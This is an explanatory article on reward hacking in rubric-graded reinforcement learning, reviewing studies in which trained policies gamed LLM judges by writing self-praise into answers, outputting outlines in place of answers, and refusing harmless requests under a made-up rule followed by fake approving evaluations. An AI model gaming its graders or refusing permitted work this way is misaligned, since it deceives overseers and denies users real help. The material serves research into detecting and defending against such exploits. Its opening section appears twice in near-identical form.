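# Failure modes and limits of LLM-graded rubric rewards in reinforcement learning

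## How rubric rewards work, and answers that praise themselves

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by having it write many answers, scoring each one, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This works best when a program can do the scoring, for example by comparing a math answer with the known solution or running tests on code. But much of what people ask of language models can't be scored this way. Nobody can write a short program that decides whether medical advice is sound and complete, or whether a party invitation has the right tone.

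The older substitute is a reward model, a network that learns from human preferences and gives each answer a single score. A rubric is instead a list of criteria, usually weighted and written for one prompt. A second language model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, and those verdicts produce the reward for the policy, the model being trained. Shan and Shao (2026) object in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a single score does not show why an answer did well, and argue that a rubric gives developers finer control over which qualities they reward. Much of the later work builds on the version of the method in *Rubrics as Rewards* by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025).

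### From a rubric to a training signal

A human expert or a strong language model first writes a rubric for each training prompt, often using a reference answer (a trusted answer to the same prompt). The policy writes several answers to the prompt. The judge checks each answer against the rubric and returns a yes or no for every criterion. A formula turns these verdicts into one number, the rubric reward, which the training algorithm uses to update the policy. In most set-ups the policy never sees the rubric, so it gets information about the criteria only through the scores.

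A rubric in *OPD Before RL* by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gives an idea of the level of detail. The question is how the pH of water depends on temperature. The rubric gives 10 points for making clear that pure water does not have a pH of 7 at every temperature, 9 points for mentioning that the self-ionization of water absorbs heat, and 4 points for noting that a pH value should come with the temperature of the measurement. The most common formula is the weighted share of criteria met:

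$$R = \frac{\text{sum of the weights of the criteria met}}{\text{sum of all the weights}}$$

If those three criteria were the whole rubric, an answer that met the first and third but not the second would score 14/23, or about 0.61.

Some rubrics also list faults and give them negative weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, credit an answer for each fault it avoids, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. In *OPD Before RL*, each fault subtracts points and the divisor includes only the positive weights, so a bad enough answer scores below zero. A stricter, all-or-nothing variant ignores the weights, and its reward is 1 if the judge marks every criterion as met and 0 otherwise.

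The update usually comes from GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares a group of answers to the same prompt. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), for example, uses groups of eight answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and, in its standard form, divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The update then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

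The division can give a small score difference the same effect as a large one. Suppose seven answers score 0.80 and one scores 0.82. The best answer then gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the others about −0.4 each. The advantages would be exactly the same if the best answer had scored 1.00. So a judge that wrongly favors one answer by 0.02 can affect the update as much as one that wrongly favors it by 0.20. If all eight answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the rubric.

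The rubric is a proxy for what makes an answer good, and the judge's verdict is a proxy for whether the answer meets the rubric. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving the quality that the developers wanted it to measure. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses a narrower definition, under which the true objective has to get worse as the reward rises. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses the term for a policy that learns to cater to the preferences of the training judge, the one that supplies the reward. Researchers cannot directly observe true quality in any of these experiments, so they approximate it with human labels, a stronger judge or a stricter reading of the same answers.

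### Writing the verdict into the answer

The crudest way for a model to raise its rubric reward is to state in its answer that the answer meets the rubric. He, Li and colleagues at Meta describe this problem in *AdvancedIF* (2025; presented at ACL 2026). They ran into it while building RIFL (Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning), which trains a model to follow long and complicated instructions. The policy and the judge both started from Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight Meta model.

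Early in the experiments, the policy began to write lines such as "all instructions are followed" or "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" into its answers, and the judge gave those answers undeserved high scores. This could work because the judge reads the answer in the same prompt that asks it whether all requirements are met, and the policy's line already states that they are. The weakness is familiar enough that Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately gave a judge a bias toward self-praise.

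Meta's team responded in two ways. They trained the judge, and they added criteria to every rubric.

To create training data for the judge, human annotators marked whether each answer met each criterion and explained why. The team fine-tuned Maverick on about 5,000 prompts labeled this way, then ran reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, using the judge's rate of agreement with the human labels as the reward. They tested the judge against human labels on new data using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the judge marks unmet criteria as met or met criteria as unmet. F1 rose from 0.515 before training to 0.656 after fine-tuning and 0.728 after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 0.723.

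That last figure also affects how much to trust the headline result. RIFL raised Maverick from 51.4 to 58.1 on AdvancedIF, a benchmark that the same team built. The gain is only as reliable as the grading by o3-mini, which agrees with people about as well as the training judge did. On IFEval, an older benchmark that a program can check, the score went from 89.9 to 90.0, though Maverick was already near the ceiling.

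The paper illustrates the effect of judge training with a request for a dragon-themed birthday invitation that uses only five exclamation points. The policy trained with the untrained judge writes an invitation, counts its exclamation points, says it will rewrite the invitation to meet the limit, and then produces one version after another. The policy trained with the fine-tuned judge writes a single clean invitation, but it still exceeds the limit, with ten exclamation points.

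The two added criteria were questions about whether the answer is clean, without odd artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation, and whether it is complete, with a last sentence that does not break off. He and colleagues write that these criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they give only qualitative evidence, a description of what happens without the criteria and one pair of answers. They do not report how many answers praised themselves with and without the criteria, or a benchmark score for a run that left the criteria out.

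In that pair, a teacher asks for a few number jokes for a kindergarten class. With the two criteria, the policy writes five jokes and stops. Without them, it follows each joke with a note in parentheses explaining which requirements the joke meets, adds a paragraph of assurances, announces a revision of the second joke, and reprints the whole set twice. The example shows why the team wanted a criterion about endings, but one example isn't enough to tell how often the exploit survived.

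### How much a penalty has to weigh

Whether an added criterion removes the incentive to cheat depends on how the reward formula uses it. For example, a rubric might have three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2. Answer A honestly meets the first two. Answer B meets only the first but claims to meet all three, and the judge accepts the claim. The added criterion, "clean response", has weight *p*, and A passes it while B fails.

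| Reward | Answer A (honest) | Answer B (false claim) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted share, no added criterion | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Weighted share, *p* = 1 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Weighted share, *p* = 2 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Weighted share, *p* = 5 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| All-or-nothing, no added criterion | 0 | 1 |
| All-or-nothing, with added criterion | 0 | 0 |

Under the weighted share, A scores (8 + *p*)/(10 + *p*) and B scores 10/(10 + *p*), so A wins only if *p* exceeds 2, the weight of what the honest answer failed to meet. On a harder prompt, where the best honest answer meets only the first criterion, *p* would have to exceed 5. A fixed penalty is therefore less likely to be large enough on prompts where honest answers miss more of the rubric.

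Without the added criterion, the all-or-nothing reward makes the exploit more attractive, because a false claim gets the full reward and an honest near miss gets nothing. With the criterion, both answers score 0, which removes the incentive for the exploit but still gives A no credit. Scoring this way can leave GRPO with little signal. If a policy meets each of ten criteria 70% of the time, independently, a given answer meets all ten less than 3% of the time, and only about one in five groups of eight answers contains any success.

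He and colleagues compared three reward designs on AdvancedIF. The all-or-nothing reward averaged 58.1, a fractional reward (the share of criteria met) 53.6, and a half-and-half hybrid of the two 55.7. They suggest that the strict reward pushes the policy to satisfy the whole rubric, and that the fractional one lets in more noise from the judge's individual errors. The arithmetic above offers another possible reason. Under the fractional reward, failing the clean-response check lowers the score only as much as failing any other criterion, so an answer that fails it but is wrongly credited with two others still scores higher.

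I would not lean hard on the ranking, however.

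## How rubric rewards work, and answers that praise themselves

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by having it write many answers, scoring each one, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This works best where a program can do the scoring, for example by comparing a math answer with the known solution or running tests on a piece of code. Much of what people ask of language models can't be checked this way. No short script can decide whether medical advice is sound and complete, or whether a party invitation has the right tone.

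An older approach uses a reward model, a network that learns from human preferences and returns a single number for an answer. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted and written for one prompt. The model in training, called the policy, writes an answer. A second language model, the judge, decides which criteria the answer meets, and those verdicts produce the policy's reward. Shan and Shao (2026) argue in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a reward model's number does not show why an answer scored well, and that a rubric gives developers finer control over which qualities they reward. Much of the later work on rubric rewards builds on the version of the method in *Rubrics as Rewards* by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025).

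### From a rubric to a training signal

A human expert or a strong language model writes a rubric for each training prompt, often with access to a reference answer (a trusted answer to the same prompt). The policy writes several answers to the prompt. The judge reads each answer alongside the rubric and returns a yes or no for every criterion. A formula combines these verdicts into one number, the rubric reward, which the training algorithm uses to update the policy. In most set-ups the policy never sees the rubric and can learn about its contents only from the scores.

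A rubric in *OPD Before RL* by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gives an idea of the level of detail. The question is how the pH of water depends on temperature. The rubric gives 10 points for making clear that pure water does not have a pH of 7 at every temperature, 9 points for mentioning that the self-ionization of water absorbs heat, and 4 points for noting that a pH value should come with the temperature of the measurement. The most common formula is the weighted share of criteria met:

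$$R = \frac{\text{sum of the weights of the criteria met}}{\text{sum of all the weights}}$$

If those three criteria made up the whole rubric, an answer that met only the first and third would score 14/23, or about 0.61.

Some rubrics also list faults and give them negative weights. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) credit an answer for each fault it avoids, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues subtract points for each fault and divide by the positive weights alone, so a bad enough answer scores below zero. A stricter, all-or-nothing reward ignores weights and is 1 if the judge marks every criterion as met, and 0 otherwise.

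The update usually comes from GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares answers to the same prompt with one another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), for example, uses groups of eight answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and, in its standard form, divides by the group's standard deviation. The update then makes answers that scored above average more likely and those below average less likely.

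The division can give small score differences a large effect. Suppose seven answers score 0.80 and one scores 0.82. The best answer then gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the others about −0.4 each. These advantages would be the same if the best answer had scored 1.00. So a judge that wrongly favors one answer by 0.02 can affect the update as much as one that wrongly favors it by 0.20. If all eight answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the rubric.

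In a rubric reward, the rubric stands in for what makes an answer good, and the judge's verdict stands in for whether the answer meets the rubric. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving the quality that the developers wanted it to measure, or while making that quality worse. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses a narrower definition, under which the true objective has to get worse as the reward rises. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) says a policy hacks when it learns to cater to the preferences of the training judge, the one that supplies the reward. Nobody can observe true quality directly, so researchers approximate it with human labels, a stronger judge or a stricter reading of the same answers.

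### Writing the verdict into the answer

The crudest way to raise a rubric reward is to write the desired verdict into the answer. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, encountered this problem at Meta while building RIFL (Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning), which trains a model to follow long and complicated instructions. They published the work at the ACL conference in July 2026. The policy and the judge both started from Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight Meta model.

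Early in the experiments, the policy began to write lines such as "all instructions are followed" or "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" into its answers, and the judge gave those answers undeserved high scores. This may have worked because the judge receives the answer as part of a prompt that also asks for an overall yes or no on whether the answer satisfies all requirements, and the policy's line supplies that yes. The weakness is familiar enough that Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately gave a judge a bias toward answers that praise themselves.

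Meta's team responded by training the judge and by adding criteria to every rubric.

To train the judge, human annotators marked whether each answer met each criterion and wrote down their reasons. The team fine-tuned Maverick on about 5,000 prompts labeled this way, then ran reinforcement learning on about 14,000, using the judge's rate of agreement with the human labels as the reward. On held-out data, the judge's F1 against human labels, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false positives and misses, rose from 0.515 originally to 0.656 after fine-tuning and 0.728 after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, reached 0.723.

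RIFL's headline result is that it raised Maverick's score from 51.4 to 58.1 on AdvancedIF, a benchmark that the same team built and that o3-mini graded. o3-mini agrees with people about as well as the training judge did, and the gain is only as reliable as its grading. On IFEval, an older benchmark that a program can check, the score went from 89.9 to 90.0, though Maverick was already near the ceiling.

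The paper illustrates the effect of judge training with a request for a dragon-themed birthday invitation that uses only five exclamation points. The policy trained under the original judge writes an invitation, counts its exclamation points, announces a rewrite to meet the limit, and then produces one version after another. The policy trained under the fine-tuned judge writes a single invitation with no tally or rewrites, but it contains ten exclamation points, twice the limit.

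The two added criteria were whether the answer is clean, without odd artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation, and whether it is complete, with a last sentence that does not break off. He and colleagues write that these criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but their evidence is qualitative, consisting of a description of what happens without the criteria and one pair of answers. They do not report how many answers contained self-praise with and without the criteria, or a benchmark score for a run without them.

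In that pair, a teacher asks for a few number jokes for a kindergarten class. With the two criteria in place, the policy writes five jokes and stops. Without them, it follows each joke with a note in parentheses explaining which requirements the joke meets, adds a paragraph of assurances, announces a revision of the second joke, and reprints the whole set more than once. The example shows why the team wanted a criterion about endings, but not how often the exploit persisted.

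### How much a penalty has to weigh

Whether an added criterion removes the incentive to cheat depends on the reward formula. For example, suppose a rubric has three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2. Answer A honestly meets the first two. Answer B meets only the first but claims to meet all three, and the judge believes it. The rubric then gains a "clean response" criterion of weight *p*, which A passes and B fails.

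| Reward | Answer A (honest) | Answer B (false claim) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted share, no added criterion | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Weighted share, *p* = 1 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Weighted share, *p* = 2 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Weighted share, *p* = 5 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| All-or-nothing, no added criterion | 0 | 1 |
| All-or-nothing, with added criterion | 0 | 0 |

Under the weighted share, A scores (8 + *p*)/(10 + *p*) and B scores 10/(10 + *p*), so A wins only if *p* exceeds 2. That threshold equals the total weight of the criteria the honest answer misses. On a harder prompt, where the best honest answer meets only the first criterion, *p* would have to exceed 5. A fixed penalty is therefore least effective on prompts where honest answers miss the most weight.

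Without the added criterion, the all-or-nothing reward makes the exploit more attractive, because a false claim earns the full reward and an honest near miss earns nothing. With the criterion, both answers score 0, so the exploit no longer earns any reward, but A still gets no credit. This can leave GRPO with little signal to learn from. If a policy meets each of ten criteria 70% of the time, independently, an answer meets all ten less than 3% of the time, and only about one in five groups of eight answers contains a success.

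He et al. compared three reward designs on AdvancedIF. The all-or-nothing reward averaged 58.1, a fractional reward (the share of criteria met) 53.6, and a half-and-half hybrid of the two 55.7. They suggest that the all-or-nothing reward pushes the policy to satisfy the whole rubric, and that the fractional reward may let in more noise from the judge's errors on individual criteria. Another possible reason is that the fractional reward weights every criterion equally. Failing the clean-response check lowers the score only as much as failing any other criterion, so an answer that fails it but is wrongly credited with two others still gains on net.

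The ranking deserves some caution, however. AdvancedIF counts an answer as a success only if it meets every criterion, so the all-or-nothing reward trains the model on the same rule the benchmark uses for scoring. The hybrid's reported average of 55.7 also looks like an error, because it repeats the first of the hybrid's three category scores (55.7, 53.3 and 49.5), which average 52.8. If 52.8 is correct, the hybrid did slightly worse than the fractional reward. The fractional reward also scored higher than the all-or-nothing reward, 64.4 to 56.4, on instructions that carry over from earlier turns of a conversation.

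An added criterion helps only if the judge fails B on it, and in RIFL the same judge grades every criterion. A judge that accepts a claim of perfection on the other criteria might accept it on the added one too. The benefit of the added criteria may well have depended on the judge's training, and the paper's examples do not separate the two effects.

### A veto, and a stricter reading of the same answers

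One way to avoid choosing *p* is to let a single failed check cancel the whole reward. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), of Ant Group and Zhejiang University, did this in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics. Early in training, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The team examined logged answers with anomalously high rewards, sorted them into recurring patterns, and wrote a separate rubric against those patterns for all later stages.

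The printed version checks for flattery, meaning an opening sentence that praises the user's question, and for self-evaluation, such as a note that calls the response comprehensive or well structured. An answer with either feature scores zero. In the worked example, A would keep its 0.8 and B would drop to 0, with no weight to tune. The drawback is that an excellent answer that opens with a polite compliment also scores zero.

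Huang and colleagues describe this check as a deterministic filter, but they print it as a prompt for a language model, so it can make mistakes like any other judge. The model only has to judge a narrow point about wording, which is probably easier than deciding whether an answer is good. They report that the defense stopped the reward spikes that had made earlier runs useless and let them train for longer, but they give no figures or comparison run for this. Their average gain of 5.2 points across open-ended benchmarks is for the whole system, not the defense alone.

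*OPD Before RL*, by Wang and colleagues, measures the exploit and compares two ways of preparing a policy for rubric training. In the baseline, the policy first imitates complete answers from a larger teacher model, which is given the rubric and instructed to maximize the score. In the team's method, the policy writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Reinforcement learning follows in both cases, with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B as the judge.

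After 600 steps on science questions, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the baseline's answers for claims of correctness or rubric compliance, compared with 1.7% for the team's own method. One baseline answer to a request for a derivation in statistical physics says that the derivation is included, that the text is at least 7,000 words long, and that "the response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it a perfect 1.000, but gave 0.648 to an answer from the other policy that contained actual formulas. In 41.2% of the baseline's groups, all eight answers received full credit, so the rubric score could not favor an honest answer over an empty one in those groups.

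The team then regraded the flagged answers with the same judge, this time instructing it to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion. The baseline's mean score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Only about three quarters of the answers were regraded, so those lost roughly 0.57 each on average. Nearly all of the drop came from the judge's new verdicts; a further check of the quotations only lowered the mean from 0.422 to 0.404. This suggests that the judge could detect the missing content but the original prompt did not require it to check. Some of the drop could also come from overly harsh grading, since the new score is still one model's verdict.

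The corresponding means for the team's own method, 0.894 before and 0.889 after, are less informative than they look, because only 1.7% of its answers were eligible for regrading and the mean could hardly change. A fairer comparison comes from held-out science questions, where a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, applied the stricter grading to every answer. There the team's method led the baseline by much smaller gaps, scoring 0.735 to 0.682 with a 3-billion-parameter policy and 0.829 to 0.815 with a 7-billion-parameter one.

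The stricter prompt was used only to grade finished answers, never to supply the reward, so its effect on training is untested. A second baseline run gives some reason to doubt fixes that target one kind of wording. Wang and colleagues suspected that the policy had picked up its boasts from the teacher's answers, so in this run they asked the teacher for a complete answer without telling it to maximize the score. The policy drifted into a different exploit, writing instructions for an answer instead of the answer itself. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it wrote bullet points telling the reader to discuss the performance implications and provide a quantitative example, and the judge gave it 30 points out of 30. By step 896, a simple rule flagged 42.6% of answers as such outlines, though the rule can also catch legitimate step-by-step advice. Regrading cut the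 mean score from 0.677 to 0.362. These outlines contain neither flattery nor self-evaluation, so the veto in *Rubric Anchors* would let them through, and Meta's two added criteria probably would too.

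## When the judge credits criteria that the answer does not meet

An answer can earn too much reward without praising itself if the judge credits a criterion that the answer does not meet. Random mistakes of this kind would mostly slow training down. But training makes whatever earns reward more common, so a policy can drift toward the kinds of answer that its judge consistently overrates.

### A weak judge and a strong one

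Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, measured how far this drift goes. They trained the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each set of prompts, they trained once with a weak judge, OpenAI's cheap GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that costs more to run. They kept the rest of the training the same.

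The reference judge was a panel of three frontier models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and most of its errors were in the answer's favor. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8% of criteria and wrongly marked only 4.4% as unmet.

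During training, the team looked every 25 steps at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and asked how many of them the panel rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2. All three panel models reject the criterion with weight 3, and two of them reject the one with weight 2. The exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. The measure is deliberately conservative, and it excludes the criterion with weight 2 because one panel model accepted it.

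Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the panel found that the policy's answers did not meet most of the criteria they were newly getting credit for. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, the medical rate under the weak judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

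The rate of wrongly credited criteria might rise somewhat even without hacking, because once a policy meets the easy criteria, the newly credited ones are harder and more often close calls. But the rates stay flat under the strong judge, which suggests that this is not the main explanation.

HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, provides an outside check. The untrained policy scored 21.4 out of 100. Under the weak judge, it peaked at 29.3 at step 200 and slipped to 27.7 by step 450. The paper puts this loss at 25% of the gain, but its scores work out to 19%. Under the strong judge, the policy reached 31.9 at step 350 and ended at 31.6. Training with the weak judge still improved the policy, but it brought no further gain after step 200 and left the policy about four points behind the one trained with the strong judge.

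The panel can also be wrong. When the team compared graders with medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B and the panel models all had F1 scores of around 80 out of 100, while GPT-4o-mini scored about 75. Some of the 15–28% that the panel rejected under the strong judge may therefore be ordinary disagreement between equally good graders. The team also trained only once per set-up, so the results don't show how much the curves would vary between runs.

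### Three kinds of generous mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 explained each error in one sentence, without naming the subject matter, and a smaller model sorted the errors into categories. One medical criterion that helps illustrate these categories requires an answer to say that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

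- **Partial credit (36.0%).** The answer says that plasma volume increases more but never mentions dilution, and the judge credits the whole criterion. Lists cause the same problem, for example when an answer gives two symptoms and the criterion asks for three.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The answer says that mild anemia is common in pregnancy, and the judge assumes the explanation that the answer left out.
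- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The answer says that blood volume changes during pregnancy, and the judge accepts the right topic in place of the specific claim.

The grading prompt included an instruction to credit a criterion only if the answer meets every part of it, but this did not prevent partial credit. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of error types were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors come from the difficulty of checking rubrics, not from one model's blind spots. That seems plausible, though the same two models described and sorted every error, and their tendencies could also make the proportions look alike.

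A different kind of test also suggests that judges can read criteria loosely. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of a criterion for each of 1,000 HealthBench conversations and left the answer unchanged. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. These figures may overstate the problem, because an answer that doesn't mention a treatment can fail both a criterion that requires recommending it and one that requires advising against it.

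### A warning signal without a judge

Having three frontier models grade every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a sign of trouble in the policy's own probabilities. They call it the self-internalization gap. For each of 300 test prompts, the policy writes ten answers with the rubric in view, which it never has during training. The team then computes the probability that the same policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric:

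$$\Delta = (\text{mean log-probability per token without the rubric}) - (\text{mean log-probability per token with it})$$

If the two means are −0.9 and −0.5, the gap is −0.4. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. This is a useful target because the untrained policy already did well when it could see the rubric. The panel gave it 0.75 on the medical prompts, about twice the highest score that the policy trained with the weak judge reached without the rubric.

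The gap kept closing until the end of training under the strong judge, but under the weak judge it stopped closing partway through, at about the time the panel's score peaked. In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of that peak. The weak judge's score kept rising, so it could not be used to tell when to stop training.

Stopping at the right time had a small benefit. In the medical runs with the weak judge, across three policy sizes, stopping by the gap lost at most 0.13 percentage points of panel reward compared with the best checkpoint, while following the training judge's score lost 0.45 to 1.81 points. The signal also measures progress toward the rubric, so it can't detect faults that the rubric omits. The same team found that even a strong judge can favor worse answers when the rubric omits such faults.

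### Planting a known bias

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang and colleagues, who gave a judge the bias toward self-praise mentioned earlier, built an environment called CHERRL to study one bias at a time. They add a bonus to an ordinary judge's score:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha \cdot b$$

Here *b* is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise, and α is the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main experiments. The policy trains on the total, but the researchers record the two parts separately. "Unbiased" means only that the score excludes the bonus, because the ordinary judge is also a language model and has its own faults.

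The team trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of prompts, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench, and tested four favored features on each: certain words, a warm tone, self-praise and a particular layout. Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations, but not for tone on VerInstruct or layout on HealthBench. The team attributes these exceptions to how rarely answers to such prompts have those features. They counted hacking as starting at the step where the bonus had opened a clear gap between the two scores and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers.

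| Training prompts | Favored feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

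The team explains the timing by the odds ratio, which compares the odds of finding the feature in good answers with the odds in poor ones, using answers from the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means that the feature is equally common in both. When good answers often contain the feature, training on quality reinforces the feature too, and the policy soon starts earning the bonus. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so training on the ordinary score initially discouraged it. Within each set of prompts, a lower ratio always went with a later onset, and this also held when the team changed α. However, six runs of one small model are limited evidence for a general rule.

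Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a simpler way to predict which pattern a policy will exploit first. They multiply how often the starting policy produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. They tested this on math problems, with judges that compare answers with a known solution rather than grade them against a rubric. In all 12 of their main runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the right pattern in only six. The patterns, such as a lone bracket in place of a solution, were so rare in the policy's natural answers that the researchers first had to add them through fine-tuning.

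Exploitation also appeared only on hard problems, where a false success is often the only success in its group and so gets a very large advantage under GRPO. If the same holds for rubrics, developers should check for exploitation first on the prompts where their policy does worst.

The last column of the table shows the harm to performance, measured on IFBench for the VerInstruct runs and on HealthBench for the others. Training without a bonus raised the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3 and the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered them to 23.7 and 36.1, well below their starting values. The self-praise bias took the longest to discover and did the most harm, and a test that stopped after 400 steps would have missed it.

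Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking. It is given the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, hypothesizes what changed, and narrows down the step at which the change began. Its best version was off from the reference onset by an average of 20 steps across the six runs and cost about five cents per run. A simpler monitor that examined fixed checkpoints one at a time detected no hacking in three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

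### Judges that reason before grading

A judge that reasons through an answer before scoring it might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this at Meta in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They trained small Qwen3 judges, some with a reasoning step and some without, to imitate the scores of a reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B. They then trained policies using the small judges' scores as the reward. Each score was a single overall rating from 0 to 9, not a rubric reward.

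Policies trained with non-reasoning judges all earned nearly perfect scores from their training judge while their reference scores fell. Using a larger judge only delayed this outcome. With reasoning judges, the reference scores also rose, slowly at first and then sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

The answers were useless, though. The researchers read 100 answers from one of these policies, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It had learned to refuse harmless requests by citing a made-up rule, and then to add text that looked like an evaluation approving of the refusal. GPT-OSS-120B kept rewarding these answers even after the team rewrote the grading instructions to target the trick. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard, where the policy won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons against a baseline model, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's o3.

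This matters for the Scale AI experiment because its strong judge was also GPT-OSS-120B. Stable exploitation rates over fewer than 500 steps do not guarantee stable rates in a longer run. A rubric may offer some protection, since a refusal can hardly meet a criterion that requires three specific symptoms, but the Meta study doesn't test that. In its closest test, a judge without reasoning was given rubrics but still returned one overall score, and the policies still hacked it. That judge agreed with the reference judge slightly more than the best reasoning judge did (89.7 to 89.3 on the same scale), so agreement on a fixed set of answers did not predict how the two would behave in training.

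### Bias, consistency and cost

Judges also favor their own writing. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, so the right verdict was known. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to mark the criterion as met if they had written the answer themselves. Using several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it. This is a reason for caution when the policy and the judge start from the same model, as they did in Meta's RIFL.

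A judge may also give a different verdict when it grades the same answer again. How often this happens varies a lot:

- In *SWE Atlas* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 graded 510 rubric items five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of them.
- In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), GPT-5 changed its verdict at least once in five gradings on 2% of criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and on 9% of those written by the weaker Qwen3-32B.
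- In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a language-model judge called Luna repeated its verdict on only 71 of 82 answer–criterion pairs (86.6%).

Luna's result comes from a small spot check, but it is close to the 14% of verdicts that changed in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), where judges chose the better of two answers without a rubric. The two coding studies attribute their low rates to criteria that each cover one self-contained requirement. Such criteria should also leave less room for partial credit. But a consistent judge can still be wrong, and a policy learns a consistent error more easily than an intermittent one.

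Price is the main reason to train with a weaker judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, the reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, while the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, cost $0.15 and $0.60. Training needs a grade for every answer at every step, so the team could afford the better judge only for periodic checks.

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, found an even wider range of costs. Grading 1,000 HealthBench answers cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, a small open-weight Google model. At those rates, grading a run of 96,000 answers would cost roughly $12,800 with Opus or $43 with Gemma.

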